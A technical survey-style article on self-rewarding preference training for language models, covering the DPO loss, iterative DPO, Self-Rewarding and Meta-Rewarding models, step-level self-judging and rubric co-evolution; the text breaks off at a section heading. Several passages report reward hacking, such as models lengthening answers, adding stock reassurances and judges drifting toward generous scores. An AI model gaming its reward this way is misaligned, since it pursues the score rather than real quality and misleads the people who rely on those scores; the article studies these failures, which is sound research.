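# Self-Rewarding and Debate-Based Preference Training for Language Models

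## Preference pairs, DPO and the repeated training loop

Self-rewarding preference training methods improve a language model using feedback from the model itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, an automatic procedure ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked answers more probable. The ranking may be based on the model's own judgement of its answers, the probabilities it assigns to them, a vote among its samples, or a debate between copies of it. Most of these methods train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and many repeat the cycle, using the model from one round to write and rank the data for the next. They are attractive because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and because people may one day struggle to judge what the models write. However, the rankings come from the model being trained, and there is no guarantee that they stay accurate.

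### From human comparisons to AI feedback

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. Sampling from the policy means drawing one token after another according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different responses. Preference training relies on this variety to form preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

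The older way of training on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, with revisions into 2026) describes three stages. First, developers fine-tune a model on human demonstrations. Second, people rank sampled responses to each prompt, typically four to nine, and developers break the rankings into pairs and use them to train a reward model, a second network that outputs one number per response, higher for the responses people preferred. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to increase its reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. If the policy drifts too far, reward hacking sets in, and the training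 reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human preference labels with a model's judgements for harmlessness only. The researchers wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses in light of them, and fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt. The researchers gave a separate feedback model the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and used the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and used the combined data in an otherwise ordinary RLHF pipeline.

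Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained only on human labels. Graded labels, such as 0.7 and 0.3, worked much better than labels of exactly 0 or 1, which Bai and colleagues attributed to the feedback model's probabilities being fairly well calibrated. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave one option a probability close to 1, and they had to limit its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to get good behaviour. Over-training also led to reward hacking, with some models becoming overly harsh or adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

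The feedback model did all its labelling before reinforcement learning began, so training the policy could not worsen the feedback model's judgement. Self-labelling, in which the policy judges its own outputs, removes that protection. Google researchers took a step towards self-labelling in 2024 when, as Wang and colleagues report, they extended AI feedback to summarisation and helpfulness and found that it could improve a policy even when the labelling model was no larger than the policy.

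### The DPO loss

RLHF usually keeps four networks in memory at once. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

The first is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response to another:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

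Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent.

The other ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximises:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model made before training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ is the weight on this divergence. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase its reward.

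This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ and collecting terms turns the maximisation into the task of minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself: the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied up or down according to reward. As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy,

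$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a probability for each label that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model, and fitting the policy $\pi_\theta$ to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

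$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, which for a response $y$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. Any term that depends only on the prompt drops out of the loss, so preference pairs give no basis for comparing implicit rewards across prompts. Implicit rewards do rank responses to the same prompt, which is why a DPO-trained model can score responses as well as write them.

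Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair on which training has already made progress. The chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 (it is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model) and the rejected one a log-ratio of −3 (about a twentieth as probable). The scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. How hard the pair pulls on the policy follows from the gradient, which for a single pair is

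$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big],$$

with $\hat r$ the implicit reward as before. The bracket raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is the pair's weight, here $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. Now suppose the label was wrong, and swap it:

| Pair | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
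|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training (policy equals reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Label agrees with what the policy has learned | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Same two responses, label flipped | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

DPO gives about 1.65 times as much weight to the pair that contradicts what the model has learned. When the labels are accurate, this helps by focusing training on what the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. When labels are inaccurate, the same weighting amplifies the mistakes. The harm depends on how many mistakes there are and whether they are random or biased in one direction.

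The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a policy can widen the gap while making both less probable. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found this on grade-school mathematics problems, where plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions as training went on. They added a term that directly rewards the policy for assigning probability to the chosen solution. One round of training with this term raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on the GSM8K test set from 55.6 to 73.1 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for plain DPO on the same pairs.

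### Repeating the loop

In its original form, DPO is an offline method. The policy trains on a fixed set of pairs, often collected from other models, and generates no responses of its own during training. On summarisation, this matched or beat RLHF. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written references about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for the reinforcement learning baseline. The models were small by later standards, with at most 6 billion parameters. A fixed set becomes less useful as the policy improves, because it covers errors the policy no longer makes and few of its new ones. Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper with open questions, including whether a DPO policy could label its own data and so use unannotated prompts.

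Iterative DPO deals with the staleness by sampling fresh pairs from the latest model in every round. Variants differ in the details, but the loop is the same:

1. Take a set of prompts, either a fixed collection or new ones that a model has written.
2. Sample several candidate responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score or compare the candidates to get labels.
4. Build preference pairs from the labels, and drop prompts whose candidates all came out equal.
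5. Train the policy on the pairs with DPO, using the model from the start of the round as the reference.
6. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

The pseudocode in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) is typical. It samples eight responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) splits a large collection of mathematics problems into parts and uses around 160,000 prompts in each round, because training on the whole collection at once makes it harder to keep the policy from shifting too far. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features inside neural networks, still follows this recipe. It runs two rounds and uses the round-one model in the second round as both the source of pairs and the reference model.

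When the reference model is updated every round, the policy and the reference start each round identical, so every implicit reward returns to zero and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, regardless of what the model learned in earlier rounds. The penalty for drift also restarts, so the model can move far from the original over several rounds even though each round stays near the last. If each round reached its exact optimum under one unchanging reward, four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the original model's probabilities by $\exp(4r/0.1)$, the same result as a single round at $\beta = 0.025$. Wang and colleagues describe the frozen reference in ordinary RLHF as an anchor against reward hacking, but iterative DPO run this way replaces the reference every round.

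Repeating the loop improves accuracy when the labels are good. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K, sampling 30 solutions per problem in each, and accuracy rose from 73.1 percent after the first round to 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 percent after the next three. To test whether more data alone explained the gain, they ran a single round on twice as many pairs. That reached only 74.8 percent, compared with 78.0 percent after two rounds, so the gain came largely from updating the model between rounds. The gain also shrank quickly with each round. For the last two rounds, the team raised the sampling temperature, which makes samples more varied, in the hope of still getting enough wrong answers to use as the rejected halves of the pairs.

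Those labels, however, came from ground truth, a correctness check that does not depend on the model. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer in the dataset, so the labels were just as reliable in round four as in round one. The experiment therefore shows what the loop can do with an outside check, but it does not test what happens when the policy also performs step 3.

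A model can produce the preference labels in step 3 in several ways. The simplest is LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model reads the responses and scores or compares them. When the judge is the policy itself, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the score is a self-reward. Labels can also come from probabilities, without a written judgement, using the implicit reward or another measure of how likely the model finds a response. A third source is agreement among samples. The model answers the same question many times, and a majority label marks responses as preferred if their final answer matches the most common one. Copies of the model can also debate. In consensus debate, they read each other's reasoning and revise their own before voting. In judged debate, they argue for and against an answer, and a separate judge decides. Steps 4 to 6 can stay the same for every source, but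 the source affects label accuracy (the share of labels that agree with ground truth or with human rankings) and how that accuracy changes from round to round.

### Online reinforcement learning

Some of the evidence on self-generated labels comes from reinforcement learning algorithms that don't form preference pairs. The two common ones are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Both sample responses from the current policy and give each a numerical reward. They then raise the probability of a response's tokens if its reward was higher than expected and reduce it if the reward was lower. Both clip the updates to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

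PPO and GRPO differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO trains a separate value model to predict the reward from each point in a response. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward. It then divides each response's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage. If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each rewarded response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal for training, much as a prompt whose responses all score the same yields no preference pair for DPO.

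For self-labelling, the more important difference is how often the model generates new samples. Iterative DPO may train on tens of thousands of pairs before it samples again. PPO takes a few gradient steps on each batch of samples, and GRPO, as Wang and colleagues describe it, takes only one. With PPO or GRPO, a flaw in the reward can therefore affect the next batch of data. Because of this kind of risk, DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models in R1's large-scale reasoning training and used rule-based checks of answers and code instead.

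*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO with GRPO on tasks with and without checkable answers. DPO with continually refreshed samples performed about as well as GRPO, and both clearly beat offline DPO. A semi-online version, which updated the sampling model less often, came close to the fully online methods. This suggests that the freshness of the samples matters more than the choice between a pairwise loss and a group average. A failure seen in GRPO with self-generated rewards may therefore also occur in iterative DPO with labels from the same source, though possibly after a different number of updates.

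## Models that judge their own answers

A model can label its own data most directly by grading its answers in writing. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University trained one model both to answer requests and, when given a grading prompt, to score answers, including its own. Earlier iterative DPO had relied on a separate, fixed reward model. The researchers wanted the policy to act as the judge so that its judging could improve during training and give each round better labels than the last.

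### Teaching a model to grade

Yuan and colleagues began with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several responses to the same prompt and ranked them. They used 3,200 of these prompts, with their top-ranked responses, as examples of how to answer.

Examples of how to judge took more work to create because Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgements. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 answering examples and had it write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each ranked response. They kept the judgements only when the order of the scores matched the human ranking. Many responses scored 4, so they also removed some examples with that score to make the set more balanced. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

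Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on both sets produced the first self-rewarding model, M1. Yuan and colleagues count this as the first of three iterations, although it involves no preference training. The next two iterations used DPO on self-labelled data and produced M2 and M3.

The loop depended heavily on the judging examples. When the researchers left them out, the model often ignored the scoring format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. Tied answers yield no preference pair, so the two DPO rounds had only 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The resulting models performed better than the supervised baseline but much worse than M2 and M3.

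### The five-point rubric

The grading prompt contains a rubric, a written list of criteria, and an answer earns one point for each criterion it meets:

1. It is relevant and gives some of the information requested.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, direct, comprehensive and well organised.
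5. It is expertly tailored to the question, with nothing extraneous.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total.

The wording of this prompt strongly affected how well the model's judgments matched people's. Yuan and colleagues compared it with a prompt from earlier work that also used a five-point scale but asked the judge to pick one of five described quality levels. They tested both prompts on the same model, fine-tuned only on the answering examples. With the additive rubric, the model ordered pairs of responses as people had in 65.1 percent of cases. With the multiple-choice prompt, it did so in 26.6 percent, and its scores had a rank correlation of −0.18 with human rankings, meaning they tended slightly to reverse the human order. Yuan and colleagues think the additive prompt works better because it lets the judge make several smaller decisions instead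 of a single overall one.

They ran this comparison on the same held-out rankings they later used to test the judge. Choosing a prompt this way may inflate the later scores a little, but it can't explain a rise from one round to the next.

### One round of self-labelling

A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts by imitating eight examples, six from the human data and two that it had generated earlier. The model being trained wrote four candidate answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times. The average of the three scores was the answer's self-reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The model then trained on these pairs with DPO, using $\beta = 0.1$.

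Suppose the best candidate gets scores of 5, 4 and 4, and the worst gets 4, 4 and 3. Their averages are 4.33 and 3.67. If the judge had given the best answer one point less and the worst answer one point more, both averages would have been 4.00 and the pair would have been dropped. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so this pair counts as much as one with scores of 5 and 1. Bai and colleagues used graded labels in *Constitutional AI*, and those labels kept the information about how close each comparison was.

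The rejected answers were necessary for the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also tried training without DPO, by adding to the supervised data 11,254 answers that the model had scored as perfect. The resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons against the supervised baseline and lost 30 percent, and they found no configuration in which this approach helped.

The model generated the labels itself, but the researchers used an outside model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each copy's answers with those of the previous copy on 253 validation prompts.

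### Better answers and longer answers

The main test of answer quality was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of 10.

| Measure | M1 (supervised) | M2 (one DPO round) | M3 (two DPO rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
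| Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled over two DPO rounds, and M3 scored above Claude 2 and one early version of GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the judge, M3 beat M2 on 47.7 percent of 256 other prompts and lost on 12.5 percent.

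However, answers became more than twice as long. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so the self-rewards may have encouraged length, and GPT-4 may then have rewarded it in the evaluation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length could account for part of the improvement. They also had three people compare each self-rewarding answer with the supervised baseline's answer on 50 prompts, and took the majority verdict. The advantage over the baseline grew with each iteration, as it had with GPT-4 as the judge. This is some evidence that the answers really improved, but the sample was small, and the annotators were the paper's authors, who could see how long each answer was, though not which model had written it.

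The gains in mathematics were small at best. The MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose by about a third of a point, while GSM8K accuracy fell in both DPO rounds. Pang and colleagues had sharply raised GSM8K accuracy in a similar model using iterative DPO with labels from ground truth. But they also trained on GSM8K problems, while the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

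### Did the judge get better?

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 percent, even though neither DPO round included any judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. The rank correlation rose from 0.279 to 0.349. Among responses the judge gave a perfect 5, the share that people had ranked highest rose from 41.5 to 44.3 percent and then fell to 43.2.

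Most of the judge's skill came from the human-filtered seed data. Before training on any judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time. The judging examples added 13.6 points, and the two self-labelled rounds together added 3.0. The paper gives no error estimates for these figures. The test prompts had an average of 2.85 ranked responses each, so if the 541 test examples are individual responses, they make up around 500 pairs. The standard error of each figure would then be about 1.8 points, which is more than the gain from either round. The differences between models are more precise than this because every model was tested on the same pairs, but a 3-point gain is still only modest evidence that the self-labelled rounds improved the judge.

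A more serious problem is that the test used human-written answers from Open Assistant. In training, the judge had to rank four samples from a single model, which are likely to be much more alike than answers by different people. The samples also grew longer with each round and closer to what the judge had already rewarded. A judge could therefore get better at ranking the fixed human answers but worse at ranking the model's own. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the labels they trained on.

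The improvement in answers shows that the labels carried some useful information, or at least information that GPT-4 also rewards, but not that the labels became more accurate. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had run the loop in only one setting, and they left open whether reward hacking could occur in it.

### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgements

In self-rewarding training, DPO teaches the model to write better answers. Its judging changes only as a side effect, because the judge uses the same parameters. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which studies image generators that score their own pictures, treats this side effect as a distinct risk, because training on a score also changes the function that produces it.

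In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Tianhao Wu and several members of the original team tried to train the judge deliberately. The same model plays three roles. As the actor, it answers prompts. As the judge, it scores the answers with the five-point rubric. As the meta-judge, it decides which of two judgements of the same answer applies the rubric more accurately.

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier project, so this system also relied on human rankings at the start. They then ran four rounds of DPO. Each round used 5,000 prompts, with seven answers per prompt and 11 judgements per answer. They needed this many judgements because answers were often too close in quality for a five-point scale to separate, and single scores frequently tied.

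#### Pairs of answers

The method also includes a rule to stop answers from growing longer. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the chosen answer is the shortest one with a score of at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min},$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one with a score of at most $(1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\, S_{\max}$. The setting $\rho$ controls how much quality, as the judge sees it, the rule can trade for brevity. With scores between 3.8 and 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, any answer scoring 4.4 or more can be chosen, and the shortest of these wins. With $\rho = 0$, the rule goes back to pairing the highest score with the lowest.

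The rule kept the average AlpacaEval answer at around 2,000 characters, but the team had to keep strengthening it, raising $\rho$ from 0 in the first round to 0.32 in the second and third and 0.4 in the fourth. When they turned the rule off for the fourth round, the average length was 2,212 characters instead of 2,003. The judge was evidently still biased toward longer answers, and the rule was counteracting that bias.

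#### Pairs of judgements

To train the judge, the team needed judgements labelled as better or worse. For each prompt, they picked the answer whose 11 judgements gave the most varied scores, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compared every pair of those judgements in both orders, making up to 110 comparisons per prompt.

The meta-judge sometimes favoured a judgement because of its position in the prompt, so the team weighted the results. If judgements in the first position won 60 percent of the time, a win from that position counted 0.4 and a win from the second position counted 0.6. The team used the weighted results to fit an Elo score for each judgement, so that the difference between two scores predicts which judgement wins. The formula is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The judgements with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair, unless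 the higher-scoring one was too long, because the meta-judge also favoured longer judgements.

The model was trained with DPO on answer pairs and judgement pairs in the first two rounds, and on answer pairs alone in the last two. The meta-judge has no information that the judge lacks, so the method can only work if the model recognises good judgements more reliably than it writes them.

#### Results for answers and for judging

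The team compared Meta-Rewarding with ordinary self-rewarding, to which they also added length control. The table's first two rows show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the advantage of longer answers. The next two show how often GPT-4 agreed with the judge about the best and worst of seven answers, with ties counted as half. The last two show the judge's agreement with human rankings from Open Assistant. All figures are percentages.

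| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
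| Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Meta-Rewarding produced better answers than self-rewarding, but the gain came oddly late. After three rounds it led by only 0.6 points, and most of its final lead appeared in the fourth round, two rounds after judge training had stopped. Differences in length control don't seem to explain this, since stronger length control in self-rewarding's fourth round raised its win rate only to 35.8 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1 percent and self-rewarding at 27.3 percent, with confidence intervals of about two points either side.

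The test against GPT-4 comes closer to measuring label accuracy than anything in the earlier paper, because the judge picks its own best and worst answers as it does in the loop. Meta-Rewarding led for the first three rounds, but self-rewarding had caught up by the fourth without any judge training. Leaving out ties raises the final agreement to 79.3 and 78.4 percent. The figures with and without ties imply that about half the pairs were ties, so the judge was often ranking answers with no clear difference between them. All the answers came from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so this test too gives little evidence of how well the judge ranked the later models' answers.

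In a harder version of the test, the team asked each model to rank the two answers in each of 170 pairs on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict whichever answer came first. The final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 percent of the pairs, compared with 56.0 percent for the original model. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few pairs the standard error is nearly 4 points.

Agreement with people peaked after the second round and fell back to almost exactly the original model's 62.8 percent by the fourth. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the decline to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. The self-rewarding baseline did not reproduce the steady rise that Yuan and colleagues had seen with Llama 2 70B either, and its agreement ended below its starting point.

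#### A growing bias towards high scores

Training the judge also biased the meta-judge toward judgements that gave higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63 percent of the time before training and 98 percent after one round. It also became more likely to prefer whichever judgement came first. When the scores were equal, the first judgement won 48 percent of comparisons before that round and 88 percent after it.

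If the meta-judge nearly always picks the more generous judgement, DPO trains the judge to score generously. After two rounds, the average score for the same set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. Most answers now scored close to the maximum, which made further improvement hard to detect. Fractional scores from the judge, such as 4.75, partly offset this, although the rubric allows only whole points. The team stopped training the judge after the second round and reported that position bias had prevented further improvement in the third.

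*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes two measures of this loss of detail. The first is the share of answer pairs within a group that receive identical rewards. The second is the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Both can be calculated without human labels, but neither shows whether the judge ranks answers correctly, because a judge could give every answer a different reward and still rank them badly.

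### Comparing single reasoning steps

Self-rewarding training was weakest in mathematics, which may be partly because the judge gave each whole solution a single score. One bad line can ruin a long solution, and a grade out of five doesn't show where the error is. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could judge such solutions. Its agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it chose the better of two candidate steps. Choosing between two steps is an easier task, since a random choice is right half the time, and this probably explains some of the difference.

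Their method therefore has the model compare individual steps. It needs more outside help at the start than the earlier methods. To teach step-by-step answering, Zhang and colleagues took 28,889 worked solutions and had OpenAI's o1 split them into numbered steps. To teach judging, they first trained a 72-billion-parameter model to score steps, using PRM800k, a dataset with correctness labels for individual steps. They used this scorer to find good and bad steps, then had o1 compare each good step with its bad counterpart in both orders and explain its choice. They kept the comparisons in which o1's choice was consistent and matched the scorer's, which left about 4,200 judging examples for training and 500 for testing.

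After learning from these examples, the model builds its own training data one step at a time:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step of a solution.
2. It compares each candidate with the other five, and a candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins.
3. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair.
4. The best candidate joins the solution, and the model moves on to the next step. If all six candidates score the same, the model discards the previous step and tries again from there.

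The DPO loss is the same as before, except that the chosen and rejected responses are single steps and the prompt includes all the steps so far. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, using 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for their method and for ordinary self-rewarding. It also gives the judge's accuracy on the 500 test comparisons.

| Model and measure | Base model | After supervised training | DPO round 1 | DPO round 2 | DPO round 3 |
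|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole-solution scores | 36.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step comparisons | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole-solution scores | 48.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step comparisons | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 7B, judge accuracy (step comparisons) | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B, judge accuracy (step comparisons) | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

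Step comparisons improved both models by more than 4 points over the three rounds. With whole-solution scores, the 7B model gained 1.2 points, and the 72B model ended lower than it started. Supervised training on the seed data helped much more, adding 15.2 points for the 7B model and 7.3 for the 72B model.

The averages also give heavy weight to two very small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. On the other four, step comparisons still come out ahead, but by a smaller margin. They gained an average of 2.6 points with the 7B model and 1.3 with the 72B model, while whole-solution scores gained 0.9 and 0.2.

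The judge didn't measurably improve during the DPO rounds. Zhang and colleagues see a slight fall followed by a recovery, and suggest that the model eventually became a better judge because it had improved at mathematics. The largest change was 1.2 points, or six of the 500 test comparisons, which is about the size of the sampling error. The result does show that three rounds of mathematics training left the judge's skill on this test intact. The test examples had passed through the same filter as the training examples, so they were all cases on which o1 and the step scorer agreed, and were probably easier than many of the comparisons in the loop.

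The model's solutions also came to have fewer, longer steps. On the MATH benchmark, the 72B model's average fell from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length, so the total length stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the model's preferences when it judges. A longer step can contain more of the solution, which may help it win a comparison with a shorter one.

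### Training the judge inside the loop since 2026

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places these methods between human evaluation and rewards that need no human evaluation. They remove human preference labels from parts of the process, but many still depend on supervised starting data, human-written prompts or a human-designed grading format. More recent work tries to remove some of these dependencies, and much of it trains the judge as well as the policy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, identifies as a central open question whether training the evaluator inside the loop removes the circularity of self-judgement or just moves it elsewhere.

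#### Rubrics that change with the prompt

One line of work replaces the fixed rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of a rubric reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score that response $y$ earns on it. The rubric of Yuan and colleagues is close to a special case, with the same five equally weighted criteria for every prompt. In newer systems, a model writes criteria for each prompt, so a request for a poem and a request for a proof no longer share a rubric.

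A rubric generator can also be trained. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses GRPO to train both the generator and the policy, and a judge gives each response one overall score under the generated rubric. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training the generator, while the judge's parameters stay fixed. The generator earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's responses correctly, so its training is limited by the accuracy of the ordering treated as correct. The criteria are in ordinary language, so people can read them to see what the system is rewarding, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

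*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) uses the same parameters to write research reports and to evaluate them. The evaluator earns a reward for choosing rubrics under which different reports on the same question reach similar conclusions. This favours stable results, which aren't necessarily correct. If every report makes the same mistake, the evaluator still earns a high reward.

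#### Limiting the influence of self-rewards

Other systems limit how much a self-generated score can affect training. The agent in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) writes itself advice before each action, and the same advice provides part of its reward. Its developers phase this reward in as the advice improves and reduce it later in training. They found that using the advice both to guide actions and to provide reward beat strong GRPO baselines in three simulated environments, including household tasks and online shopping.

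*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images and text, uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge's scores adjust a reward based on how much the model's answers agree. Using the scores directly as the reward often made training unstable. A score of 0.8 on one question didn't mean the same as 0.8 on another, so a few high-scoring responses could dominate the updates and pull the policy towards the judge's preferences. Freezing the judge kept its standards from drifting but didn't prevent this instability. CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding, two other successors to the original method, instead change how the loop forms or weights its preference pairs.

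#### J-Zero: labels from how an answer was made

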